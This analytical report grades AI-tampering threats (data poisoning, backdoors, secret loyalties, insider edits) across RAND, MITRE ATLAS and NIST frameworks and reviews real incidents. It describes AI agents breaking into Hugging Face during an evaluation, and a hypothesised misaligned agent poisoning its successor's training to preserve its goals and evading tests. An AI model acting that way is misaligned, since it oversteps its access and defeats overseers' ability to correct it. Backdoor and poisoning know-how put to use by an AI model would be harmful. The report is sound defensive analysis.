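ATLAS used to have separate entries for publishing poisoned datasets, models and agent tools, including AML.T0058 for models. In July 2026 MITRE grouped all three under Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts. For the state service, the entry closest to the swap itself is Container Registry, in which an attacker overwrites a stored software package that may contain a model. It fits only if the developer stores its models that way. Valid Accounts is an awkward fit for the engineer, since MITRE defines it as obtaining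 and abusing the credentials of existing accounts, and the engineer already has an account.

The white-box labels use the narrower meaning of the term, which doesn't require access to the training data. Under NIST's general definition, the hobbyist and probably the engineer would be grey-box.

### Why the grades disagree

The hobbyist and the state service are three levels apart on RAND's scale, yet both have model control in NIST's terms, because the scale and the category describe different parts of the attack. Both do similar work to retrain a copy. The hobbyist gets that copy for free and has nowhere to put the altered one back, while the state service spends most of its effort getting a copy and putting the altered one back.

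NIST's categories leave out that difference because they don't record whose copy the attacker controls. A model on a hobbyist's laptop and a model that millions of people are about to use both count as controlled. NIST also leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, so its grade for the state service's attack doesn't include the break-in, which is the hardest part.

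The OC level has the opposite weakness. It describes the break-in well but makes the hobbyist look incapable of an attack that is already half finished. The hobbyist still needs users, and a larger hacking team wouldn't necessarily supply them.

The engineer's grade is misleading in a different way. The engineer may spend nothing, yet shares OC3 with ten-person crime groups, and RAND's table of scores for that level misrepresents what the engineer can do. RAND explains that each score describes whichever attacker in the level is best at that attack. OC3 scores 4 for finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw, meaning a 60–80% chance of success, but that score is for experienced hackers, and a research engineer might have almost no chance. The same level scores 1 for planting an employee in a sensitive job, although the engineer already works in such a job.

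NIST's label of training data control describes the engineer more accurately, but it also applies to the outsider. NIST defines it as control of a subset of the training data, without specifying how large the subset is or how sure the attacker can be of controlling it. The label therefore doesn't distinguish the engineer, who can check that the altered examples are in the final set, from the outsider, who has to guess.

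The outsider looks weak by both measures but may still reach a leading model, because the developer collects the text, brings it inside its own network and trains on it. The same page can also end up in several developers' datasets, so poisoning a public archive is closer to a single attempt on many targets. RAND's scores describe one attacker's chance against one arbitrary target.

The outsider is still no more dangerous than the state service, because the outsider's attack will usually fail, and the outsider may never know why. A low grade accurately reflects that attack's chance of success, but it is a poor guide to how much damage the attack would do if it succeeded.

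### Changing the target

A hobbyist can upload a model and wait for some strangers to download it, but needs a reputation to get a particular company to build a product on it. In MITRE's entry for AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (AML.T0111), attackers use a history of real projects and downloads to look trustworthy. In a related entry, AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109), they publish something harmless first and release the malicious version once people rely on it.

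That plan might take six months, which would give the hobbyist the staff and budget of an OC1 operation but the timescale of OC3. RAND's definitions don't specify which should count for more. RAND calls the levels thresholds along a continuum and advises readers to choose whichever "best fits", but that advice works better for operations that are large or small in every respect.

A state service's options depend partly on where the developer is located. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret, but it warns that weights will be much harder for companies to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. Such a service might not need an OC4 hacking operation against a developer in its own country, because it could pressure the company or send officers to the building. It would still need someone who could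 alter the model without making it noticeably worse.

### Changing the defences

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers sign saved models cryptographically and check them at each stage of development. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so a swapped model would fail the check unless the state service also had the key or could disable the check.

RAND's closest attack vector is gaining access to secret material that undermines a security protocol. RAND scores this only 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. As a rough illustration, suppose the state service has an 80% chance of completing the rest of the break-in. If it has a 30% chance of getting the key, the middle of the band for a score of 2, its overall chance falls to 24% (0.8 × 0.3). An OC5 operation with a 50% chance of getting the key would have a 40% chance overall. The true figures could be quite different,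 but signing could plausibly turn an attack that suits OC4 into one that needs OC5.

A signature, like a checksum, would do nothing about the engineer's altered data. Requiring a colleague to approve every change to the data would help more, because the engineer would then need either an accomplice or a change subtle enough to pass review. Access would be harder to get and might replace benefit as the engineer's hardest requirement, but the OC level would stay the same, since RAND puts insiders at OC3 whether or not their company reviews their work.

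Better filters mainly affect the outsider. If a developer's filters let through a tenth as much planted text as in Graf and colleagues' simulation, the outsider would have to try about 1.9 million pages, and an OC1 budget would allow only a twentieth of a cent per page. Strict enough filters would move the attack out of OC1, but the outsider's knowledge and control, as NIST describes them, would not change.

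Any one developer's security can do little to stop the hobbyist. The relevant defences are in the hands of registries and users, who can check where a model came from and test it before relying on it.

### Changing the behaviour

If all four attackers wanted a broad secret loyalty instead of a backdoor with a fixed trigger, their grades would barely change, although the task may be much harder.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that a basic backdoor and a sophisticated secret loyalty differ mainly in how capable the model is, and that the attack itself may be technically identical. The same poisoned data might produce a simple bias in a weak model and scheming in a stronger one. If they are right, it makes sense for the ATLAS entries and OC levels to stay the same, since the attacker takes the same steps. But the attacker would also depend on the model being capable enough to pursue somebody's interests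 by itself, which none of the grades reflect.

Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether an outsider could create such a loyalty through pre-training data, because it may require more precise changes than planted text allows. The engineer has a better chance because their data goes directly into post-training and they may be able to test the result. The hobbyist can experiment as often as time and money allow, but only on models that are free to download. The state service can do the same with a stolen frontier model, which makes the theft more valuable than it would be for a simple backdoor.

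Counting the capabilities each attack needs under NIST's categories can even make the loyalty look easier than the backdoor, although the attacker has to teach the model something far more complicated. An always-active loyalty has no trigger, so the attacker needs to control only the training data, while the backdoor also requires control over the inputs.

*Poison Training Data*, an older version of MITRE ATLAS's Training Data Poisoning entry, describes a planted vulnerability that a trigger activates later. A rater who followed that wording closely might not know where to put a loyalty without a trigger. The July 2026 version also lists targeted errors, biased or unsafe behaviour and lower performance, so such a loyalty now fits the entry more easily.

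An attacker who wanted only to make the model perform worse would need less skill than either. NIST would classify that attack as an "availability breakdown" instead of an "integrity violation", even if the attacker had changed the same files.

### Five tests of fit

A framework for grading tamperers should cover attacks on integrity. It should keep an attacker's access separate from the attacker's resources, account for machine-learning skill, and include delivery and benefit. Two people who use it to grade the same attack should also reach the same grade. All the scores below are judgements.

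| Test | RAND's levels | MITRE ATLAS | NIST's categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers integrity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separates access from resources | No | Partly | Partly |
| Counts machine-learning skill | No | No | No |
| Includes delivery and benefit | No | Yes, but without grading them | Partly |
| Two raters would agree | Partly | Partly | Mostly on control, less on knowledge |

RAND's framework fails the integrity test because it was designed to study theft. NIST's passes, but it defines integrity more broadly than people who worry about tampering do. Its "integrity violation" is any deliberate interference that makes a system misperform in the way the attacker wants, so putting stickers on a road sign can count even though it doesn't change the model.

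RAND fails the test of separation because its final grade combines prior access with people and money. ATLAS has separate tactics for gaining access and acquiring resources, but doesn't measure how much access or how many resources an attack requires. NIST describes access in some detail but has no category for money, staff or time.

None of the frameworks properly measures machine-learning skill, although NIST's knowledge scale is easy to mistake for a measure of it. A person who downloads an open-weight model has the knowledge of its weights needed for a white-box attack but may have no idea how to train it.

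ATLAS covers delivery and benefit best, with entries for publishing a model, getting it into a victim's supply chain and causing harm. NIST's control over inputs covers placing a trigger, and its list of attackers' objectives covers what happens to the system. Neither part of NIST's taxonomy covers why anyone would choose the altered model or what the attacker gains from it, which are the hardest questions for the hobbyist and the engineer.

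The engineer's case also shows how much benefit depends on non-technical factors such as the law. Banerjee and Aarne say the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in other cases, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested it against an employee who subverted a model through authorised access. An engineer deciding whether to take the risk would care more about this legal uncertainty than about any of the technical grades.

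Agreement between raters is the hardest test to score without an experiment in which a group of security specialists grade the same written cases. Judging from the four cases, most specialists using RAND's scale would probably agree about the engineer and the hobbyist, while some would move the outsider to OC2 or the state service to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues required that security professionals be able to tell each attack vector from the others, but that tests individual vectors, and an operation usually combines several.

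Raters using ATLAS would probably agree on the main entry for each case but differ on how many others to add. One might list the outsider's text only as Training Data Poisoning, while another might add the supply chain entry because the text arrives through a source the developer relies on. Some of MITRE's newer entries on agent tools include notes on when a neighbouring entry applies instead, and similar notes would be useful for data poisoning. Raters also need to use the same release. ATLAS now changes every month, according to Cunningham and Dotter, and last year's catalogue has a different identifier for the hobbyist's upload.

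Raters would probably agree most readily on NIST's control categories. They can usually tell whether an attacker can change the data, the model or neither, and they don't have to estimate a budget. They would disagree more about "white-box" because the term has two meanings.

### Using all three together

Each framework can be used alongside the others, although they weren't designed as a set. NIST leaves conventional break-ins to other taxonomies. RAND consulted both ATLAS and an earlier draft of the NIST guide, then wrote its own list of attack vectors to focus on weight theft and avoid unnecessary terminology.

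Combining the frameworks separates attackers that a single grade lumps together. The outsider and the hobbyist are both OC1, but the outsider controls a tiny part of a developer's data, while the hobbyist controls a whole model that nobody uses yet. A crime group and the engineer are both OC3, but the crime group starts with no control and the engineer starts with control of the data. Increasing a developer's network security budget would therefore do little to stop the engineer and nothing to stop the hobbyist.

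The combination is also useful for attacks that cross the boundaries between the four cases. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional example set in 2028. Chinese intelligence operatives steal the credentials of several pre-training engineers at an AI company and use the access to work out how its data filters behave. They then write material that will pass the filters and plant it in public code repositories, so they don't need permission to change any files inside the company. The company trains a coding agent on the planted material.

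RAND would rate this as a state operation, OC4 or higher. ATLAS would list the credentials and the poisoned data as separate steps. In NIST's terms, the operatives gain grey-box knowledge from the break-in and training data control from the public web. Only the three descriptions together show that stealing the details of the filters is what makes the tampering likely to work. A company that treats its filters as unimportant because they aren't model weights would leave the information most useful to the attackers unguarded. Keeping the filters secret wouldn't stop the outsider from guessing, but it would remove the state service's advantage over them.

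The combined description still omits the chance that planted text survives filtering and later training, and the number of people who will choose a stranger's model from a registry. Estimating these requires experiments and download records. The description also doesn't distinguish between skilled and unskilled attackers with the same resources. Two hobbyists might each have $1,000, a spare week and a copy of the same open-weight model. All three frameworks would describe them identically even if one had fine-tuned dozens of models and the other had never trained anything.

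## Who has tampered with AI systems so far?

Nobody has convincingly shown in public that an attacker hid a backdoor in a model that other people then used. No known attack uses a published method for building misaligned models. Most incidents that people call tampering involve an insider causing visible disruption, ordinary malware packaged with a model, or propaganda that ended up in training data.

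The OC levels in this table are judgements, because nobody has published the staff numbers or budget behind any of the cases.

| Case | Actor | Access | Effect | Evidence | Nearest OC level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Members of the public | Conversation with the chatbot | Users quickly changed how it behaved | Strong | OC1 |
| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern | Code for an internal training project | Disrupted training, with no report of an altered model | The company's allegations | OC3 (insider), loosely |
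| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | A security researcher | A public code repository | The model dropped its safety rules after one prompt | Weak on the cause | OC1 |
| Grok, 2025 | An employee of xAI | The chatbot's prompt | Off-topic replies about South African politics | Strong | OC3 (insider) |
| Fake OpenAI model, 2026 | Unidentified criminals | Their own uploads to a registry | Malware that steals passwords, with no change to a model's behaviour | Strong | OC2 |
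| Pravda network, since 2023 | Pro-Kremlin websites | The public web | Articles in a major web archive, with an unknown effect on models | Strong on presence, weak on effect | OC3 or OC4 |

Lists of real attacks can include research. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a report for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, presents four "real-world" cases. One is a 2018 study of how poisoned data could mislead a model that sets doses of the drug warfarin. Another concerns Wikipedia and the LAION image datasets, where the $60 estimate describes a possible attack rather than one that happened. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a real incident, in which users changed the system's behaviour just by talking to it. Few attackers could repeat it, because most current models don't update their weights during a conversation.

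### Did planted text change DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored" R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories. Their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post that Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) wrote for the AI security company 0DIN.

The post's evidence is R1's response to one prompt, which mentioned Pliny's work on "liberating" AI models and asked R1 to liberate itself in the same way. R1 did so without a live internet connection. Pliny had a public repository of jailbreaks (prompts that get models to break their safety rules) for more than 25 models, and Figueroa concluded that R1 must have learned the behaviour from it.

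That is possible, but the prompt might have worked for other reasons. R1's training data could have included news stories or social media posts about Pliny. The request to act "liberated" could also have worked regardless of the name attached to it. Two simple checks would be to repeat the prompt with an invented name and to try it on models whose training data predates the repository. Figueroa and Pliny report neither check, and they did not look for the repository in R1's training data, which DeepSeek has not published.

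The confirmation they cite is a post on X in which Figueroa labelled the case data poisoning. They also point to a July 2024 prediction that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models. The timing fits, but it would also fit anything else people put online that summer.

Even if R1 did learn from the repository, it isn't clear that anyone attacked the model. Figueroa and Pliny define data poisoning as intentional but describe no plan to influence DeepSeek. Someone who publishes jailbreaks for others to use hasn't obviously tampered with a model just because its developer collected the page. The case is reasonable evidence that R1 had a weakness, but weak evidence that one person can backdoor a leading model from outside.

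### Two insiders

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with a model training project. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance alleges that the intern altered code in June and July because of a grievance over how the company allocated resources. ByteDance sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology.

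Accounts of the damage differ. Posts on social media claimed that the intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 high-end chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, gave a figure of $10 million in the headline. ByteDance called the rumours exaggerated and said that the episode had not affected its commercial projects or its large language models (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*). Yet Insurance Journal (2024) said the lawsuit was about an attack on infrastructure for training large language models. ByteDance had reason to understate the damage in public, but it also had reason to overstate it in court, where it claimed only $1.1 million, so the larger rumours are probably wrong.

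If the allegations are true, the intern interfered with a training process, but nobody has reported that this altered a model's behaviour. An intern also has less access than the senior researcher in RAND's example of an OC3 insider. The case is still informative about motive, since an insider acting on a grievance doesn't need a buyer for the altered model.

The second insider case involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2025 someone changed Grok's prompt on the social network X, instructing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about business software. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that it had bypassed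 the review process for prompts. xAI did not name the person responsible, but Newsday (2025) reported that it was an employee. When users asked, Grok also attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot has no special knowledge of who edited its prompt.

The prompt is a set of standing instructions that the system adds to each user's request. Changing it does not alter the model's weights, so the incident was not model tampering. xAI reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could review them. Neither step would have helped if the employee had altered post-training data instead.

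The incident shows that an insider may need few resources to tamper with an AI system. The employee didn't have to train a model or attract users, because Grok was already trained and had users. But the tampering was obvious, and people noticed within a day because Grok was raising South African politics in conversations about software.

### Malware in model repositories

Hugging Face, a platform where people share open models, has hosted many malicious uploads. The well-documented ones from 2026 attack the computer that runs the model but do not change the model's behaviour.

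In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The attackers instructed users to run an accompanying script, which downloaded a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated that number. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had automatically generated names that followed one of two patterns.

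The attackers had working malware, several internet domains and a supply of fake accounts, which suggests they were at OC2. HiddenLayer also found infrastructure shared with another malware campaign. If one larger group ran both campaigns, it might rank at OC3.

Malicious code can also sit inside the weight file. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a Hugging Face upload that used pickle, a file format that can run code when someone opens it. Loading the supposed weights made the computer collect sensitive files and contact outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the upload as unsafe, but anyone could still download it when Ali reported it.

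Users can defend against malicious code in a weight file by scanning for it or by choosing a format that holds only numbers. Neither measure would stop a backdoor that an attacker trained into the model, because such a backdoor consists only of numbers.

These cases fit Banerjee and Aarne's view that criminals have easier ways to make money than altering a model. But in the fake OpenAI release, criminals tackled delivery, the hardest requirement for a hobbyist, by imitating a trusted name and faking popularity. They could promote an altered model the same way if they had a reason to.

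In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the evaluator METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hugging Face reported no evidence that anyone altered the public models or datasets it hosts (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The agents gained write access to some systems, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it shipped.

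### Propaganda in the training data

The best-known suspected attempt by a state to influence training data is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites investigations that counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the sites seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). Researchers call this "LLM grooming".

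Some of the material has reached at least the first stage of the training pipeline. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found that the Common Crawl web archive contained 37 articles from the network's English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

That is far more than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but the comparison is misleading. Those documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger, while propaganda has to shift what a model says about a subject that many other pages also cover. Graf and colleagues' attempt to make models favour one company is a closer parallel, and it poisoned 0.1% of the training data. Each release of Common Crawl holds about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one release, they would make up 0.002% of it, a fiftieth of the share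 in Graf and colleagues' experiment. The network might still matter on subjects that few other sites write about.

DFRLab tested whether text of this kind had reached a finished model by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a known article and checking whether it could supply the rest. Llama completed a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The test couldn't show whether the Pravda network's articles had reached the model, because most of them appeared after Llama's training data ended in December 2023.

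Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but Llama reproduced none of the text that DFRLab tried. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, built many of its sites so that the text appeared only after a browser ran a script. Common Crawl's software doesn't run scripts, so it saved empty pages. Press releases on the same network didn't have this problem, and Llama could recite one from a Chinese state broadcaster. Success seems to have depended on web design and luck at least as much as on the sponsoring state's resources.

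DFRLab's tests indicate that Llama was trained on some state propaganda, but they don't establish DFRLab's broader conclusion that training data "has already been compromised". A model can reproduce an article without treating its claims as true or repeating them to users. RT also publishes for human readers, so the presence of its articles doesn't show that anyone planted them in the training data.

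Tests of chatbots' answers have given conflicting results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found little evidence of grooming. Working from Manchester and Bern, they gave 13 prompts to four chatbots. According to a summary by UTS (2025), 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Alyukov and colleagues think such references appear mainly where reliable sources have written little. Their sample was small, and the choice of questions probably explains much of the difference from NewsGuard's result. Many chatbots also search the web while answering, so a chatbot may cite a Pravda site without the model having learned anything from it. Developers can block a site from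 search results without retraining the model.

There is better evidence that governments influence models through ordinary control of the press. In one of the six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That comparison is correlational, so differences between the languages could explain part of the result. State outlets can produce a large share of the text available in a small language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that they produced up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

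A government that controls its newspapers for domestic reasons may influence what models output more than any covert campaign in the public record, and it needs no machine-learning skill to do so. This isn't tampering, because developers choose to collect what those newspapers print. Developers can respond to both state-controlled news and covert campaigns by filtering their training data. TildeOpen's developers removed domains that the European Union has sanctioned, including the Pravda network, before training their model.

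### What the attackers needed

None of these attackers needed to know how to train a model. The criminals on Hugging Face could write malware, and the Pravda network could run websites on a large scale. Changing Grok's prompt required only permission or a way round the review process. ByteDance's former intern may well have had machine-learning skill, but disrupting a training run takes less of it than making the finished model behave in a chosen way.

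Access explains more of what these attackers achieved. The two insiders could reach systems that outsiders could not, and one of them changed what a popular chatbot told its users. The outsiders worked in places where anyone can publish, and among them only Tay's users clearly changed how a system behaved.

No case involves a sleeper agent, emergent misalignment, an inductive backdoor or a trained-in secret loyalty. MITRE's labels are consistent with this, since the ATLAS release of November 2025 listed Poison AI Model as demonstrated but not realized. The reasons are probably that criminals have better options and that the methods are new. *Sleeper Agents* dates from 2024, and emergent misalignment from 2025. Difficulty is not a good explanation, because such models can be easy to build. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a security company's blog post,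 describes how one person made backdoored coding models, training each on a single graphics chip in between 14 minutes and a few hours. An attacker could also have used a published method without leaving any sign of it, because a model's weights don't show whether its maker followed a paper.

### Why missing cases prove little about states

The known cases were discovered because they were easy to notice. Grok's replies appeared in public, and HiddenLayer could watch the malware send out stolen data. A good backdoor is much harder to notice, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that investigators can't assume they know its trigger or its effect. Hershkovitz adds that an attacker can plant a dormant change well before a crisis, leaving defenders unsure whether any given model is clean.

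The arithmetic of this bias is the same as for repeated break-in attempts. If n attacks have succeeded and each has the same independent chance q of becoming public, the chance that all of them stay secret is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a clumsy attack has an 80% chance of becoming public and a skilled one has a 5% chance. Two clumsy attacks would both stay secret only 4% of the time (0.2²), while ten skilled attacks would all stay secret about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). These probabilities are invented, but skilled attacks probably do become public less often than clumsy ones.

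The same figures show how much the silence should change someone's estimate. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that a certain state has backdoored one model or none. If such an attack would become public 80% of the time, hearing nothing should lower their estimate that it happened from 50% to about 17%. If it would become public only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 49%. Silence is therefore almost no evidence against a skilled state attack, though it isn't evidence for one.

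The lack of reported cases is somewhat stronger evidence that amateurs haven't tampered with models than that more skilled attackers haven't, because amateurs make mistakes and some of them boast. It would be stronger still if registries routinely tested how uploaded models behave as well as scanning them for malicious code.

Some attacks may be missing from the record because the victims did not disclose them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government set up a centre where AI developers and security agencies can share information about threats with each other. This could bring such attacks to light, but not backdoors that developers have never noticed.

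## Do newer attacker profiles fit tampering better?

Little is publicly known about skilled attackers, so developers also have to consider people who might tamper with a model but have not been caught doing it. Two profiling schemes from 2026 describe such people in more detail than the older frameworks. Banerjee and Aarne's scheme covers motive and access, so it fits tampering better than RAND's levels, but some of its likelihood judgements are based on little evidence. Zhang's scheme includes machine-learning skill, which the older frameworks leave out, but it has no attribute for access to the model under attack.

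### Four kinds of attacker

Banerjee and Aarne expect attacks on the integrity of frontier models to come mainly from four kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Motive | Technical capability | Constraints | Access | Consequences if caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Geopolitical competition, intelligence, sabotage | Very high | Few limits on budget | Break-ins, recruited insiders, suppliers, social engineering | Diplomatic costs, possible sanctions |
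| Insider | Ideology, foreign recruitment, personal grievance | High | One person's access and expertise | Direct access to training systems and data | Criminal prosecution |
| Misaligned AI agent | Goals that emerged during training | Depends on the model | The environment it runs in | Direct access to training systems and data | Retraining, modification or shutdown |
| Terrorist organisation | A political agenda, military advantage | Moderate | Tight limits on money and expertise | Poisoning public datasets | Military retaliation, criminal prosecution |

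RAND's levels include neither motive nor the consequences of getting caught, and both affect whether an attacker thinks tampering is worth the risk. An engineer who could probably alter training data unnoticed may still not want to risk prison. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that an AI agent with goals of its own might tamper with its successor's training to preserve those goals. For such an agent, the prospect of being retrained if caught could encourage tampering instead of deterring it.

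The capability column is less useful. For states, it lists secret software flaws and sophisticated tradecraft, which help with a break-in but not with training a model. For insiders, it lists "legitimate access", which isn't a skill. The table also has no category for a hobbyist who uploads a retrained open-weight model, because Banerjee and Aarne cover only frontier systems.

### What the likelihood judgements rest on

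Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. They rate insiders as moderately likely, because legal penalties deter some people but those who act have a good chance of success. They also think terrorist organisations are moderately likely to try, though less likely than states to succeed. They give no rating for misaligned AI agents. They thought these agents probably lacked the necessary intelligence, agency and situational awareness at the time but could acquire them soon.

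For states, Banerjee and Aarne point to similar past operations, including Stuxnet and Triton, malicious software that targeted industrial control systems. These cases are good evidence that sophisticated attackers will sabotage machinery, but not that they see AI models as worthwhile targets. In a footnote, Banerjee and Aarne agree that attacks meant only to worsen a model's performance are unlikely for now, because AI isn't yet central to weapons development. Their concern about such attacks therefore depends on a forecast.

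There is more public evidence of interference by insiders than by states. If the allegations against ByteDance's former intern are true, two insiders have recently interfered with AI systems, while no state is known to have altered a model. But a skilled state attack is less likely to become public, so the number of known cases doesn't show whether insiders should rank above states.

The judgement about terrorists has the least support. Banerjee and Aarne cite no case of a terrorist group trying to alter a model. They suggest a group might want a backdoor in American military drones, but expect terrorists to be limited to crude poisoning of public datasets, which seems unlikely to reach a drone's training data. Slanting a public chatbot towards the group's cause is more plausible. Money probably wouldn't stop a group, since poisoning part of a public dataset can cost less than $100.

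The judgement about AI agents has become outdated the fastest. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They aren't known to have altered any models, but the break-in makes it harder to argue that AI agents can't get the access they would need to tamper with one. One of Anthropic's risk reports lists "Poisoning the training data of future models" among the ways its AI could cause harm.

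Existing scales are poorly suited to grading a misaligned AI agent. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that the risk from a misaligned model inside a government agency can be functionally indistinguishable from the risk from human staff. The term "insider" describes the agent's access well, but staff numbers and budgets mean little for software that can run as many copies on its developer's computers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* instead grades models by their autonomy and their ability to deceive. At the second of its three tiers, a model can reliably evade many kinds of test and might insert hidden flaws that survive expert review. These abilities are much closer to what tampering requires than staff numbers or budgets are.

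### Could tampering pay criminals?

Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main attackers. They argue that tampering pays much less than ransomware or theft, and too little to justify the technical sophistication it requires. The claim about sophistication is hard to reconcile with their expectation that terrorists will try simple attacks despite limited skills. Criminals could try the same attacks, so only the low payoff can justify leaving them off the list.

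In one scheme they describe, an attacker could poison a language model that investment firms rely on for analysis, making it too optimistic about certain shares. The attacker would buy those shares before the model's advice spreads and sell after the price rises, without needing to steal anything or get a trigger to the victim. But nobody can predict how much a model will influence real trades, and regulators watch for unusual trades. An outsider who poisons public data also doesn't know when the altered model will be released, or whether it will be. Someone who supplies fine-tuning data directly to an investment firm might have a better idea.

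Even a profitable attack may not attract criminals if they can make more money in other ways. Suppose a tampering attempt costs $100,000 and has a 10% chance of bringing in $2 million. The expected profit is $100,000 (0.1 × $2 million − $100,000). If a gang can expect $500,000 from a ransomware attack that takes the same effort, it will choose ransomware. If better defences reduced the expected profit from ransomware to $50,000, the same gang would have a reason to switch. These figures are invented, but the low ranking could change in the same way, without any advance in tampering.

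A gang could also tamper for a client, such as a state that wants to hide its involvement. The client would then supply the motive and the money, so the gang wouldn't need to profit from the model's behaviour.

For now, though, Banerjee and Aarne are probably right about frontier models, if not about agents that run on a victim's own computer.

### Executives who approve their own access

Banerjee and Aarne count executives as insiders but single them out for scrutiny. Senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews that might expose them. Banerjee and Aarne cite the scandals at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as examples of what can happen when powerful people aren't accountable. Those cases are evidence that corporate leaders sometimes deceive the public on a large scale, but none involved altering an AI model.

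In a later post, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee is most concerned about AI company leaders and states. He expects senior executives and technical leads to be among the last people AI replaces, which would give them more time to act. He also expects several states to have secret insiders at frontier companies by the time AI can automate AI research.

He estimates that auditors need to consider roughly 25 high-priority people as possible beneficiaries of a secret loyalty, including senior officials in several countries and the leaders of AI companies. Adding everyone with technical access to training would bring the number to between 500 and 2,000. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each person on such a list, which they couldn't do with only a description of an attacker's budget and skills.

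There is little public evidence about executives and secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This case shows that a released model can give one person's views special weight, but not that anyone deliberately trained it to do so.

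RAND's OC3 doesn't distinguish an executive from any other insider with significant access. A better grade would depend on who could stop the person. If a company requires a colleague to approve every change to its training data, an executive who can waive that rule doesn't need the approval an engineer would, but may need an engineer to do the work. The executive should therefore be graded higher than the engineer for access and probably lower for hands-on skill. Defences that the executive can switch off shouldn't count in the grade.

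This grade could change if the company changed its rules. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends "zero-trust" controls on access to training, including for executives. Under zero trust, a system checks every request for access, whoever makes it. If no one person could waive those checks, an executive would pose a risk closer to that of other insiders.

### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang describes attackers by their means rather than by type of person or organisation. The scheme is for developers who test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Zhang wants them to state in advance which attacker a test represents.

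Each attribute has four or five tiers. The last column applies them to the research engineer who alters post-training data at a leading AI company:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Research engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | S1: uses a model through existing interfaces | S5: makes breakthroughs in what AI can do | S4: can retrain a model's weights |
| Prior domain knowledge | P1: knows nothing relevant | P5: has intuitive mastery | Unclear |
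| Organisational capacity | C1: one person or a small cluster | C5: an institution of 100 or more people | C1 |
| Operational infrastructure | I1: publicly available resources | I4: large, permanent facilities | I2: restricted resources through an employer |
| Financial capacity | F1: under $1,000 | F5: over $10 million | F1 |
| Time horizon | T1: under 24 hours | T5: over six months | T4: one to six months, if the plan takes that long |

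Technical sophistication is a useful addition because it separates hobbyists whom the older frameworks describe identically. A hobbyist who has fine-tuned dozens of models would be at S4, while one who has only used chatbots would be at S1.

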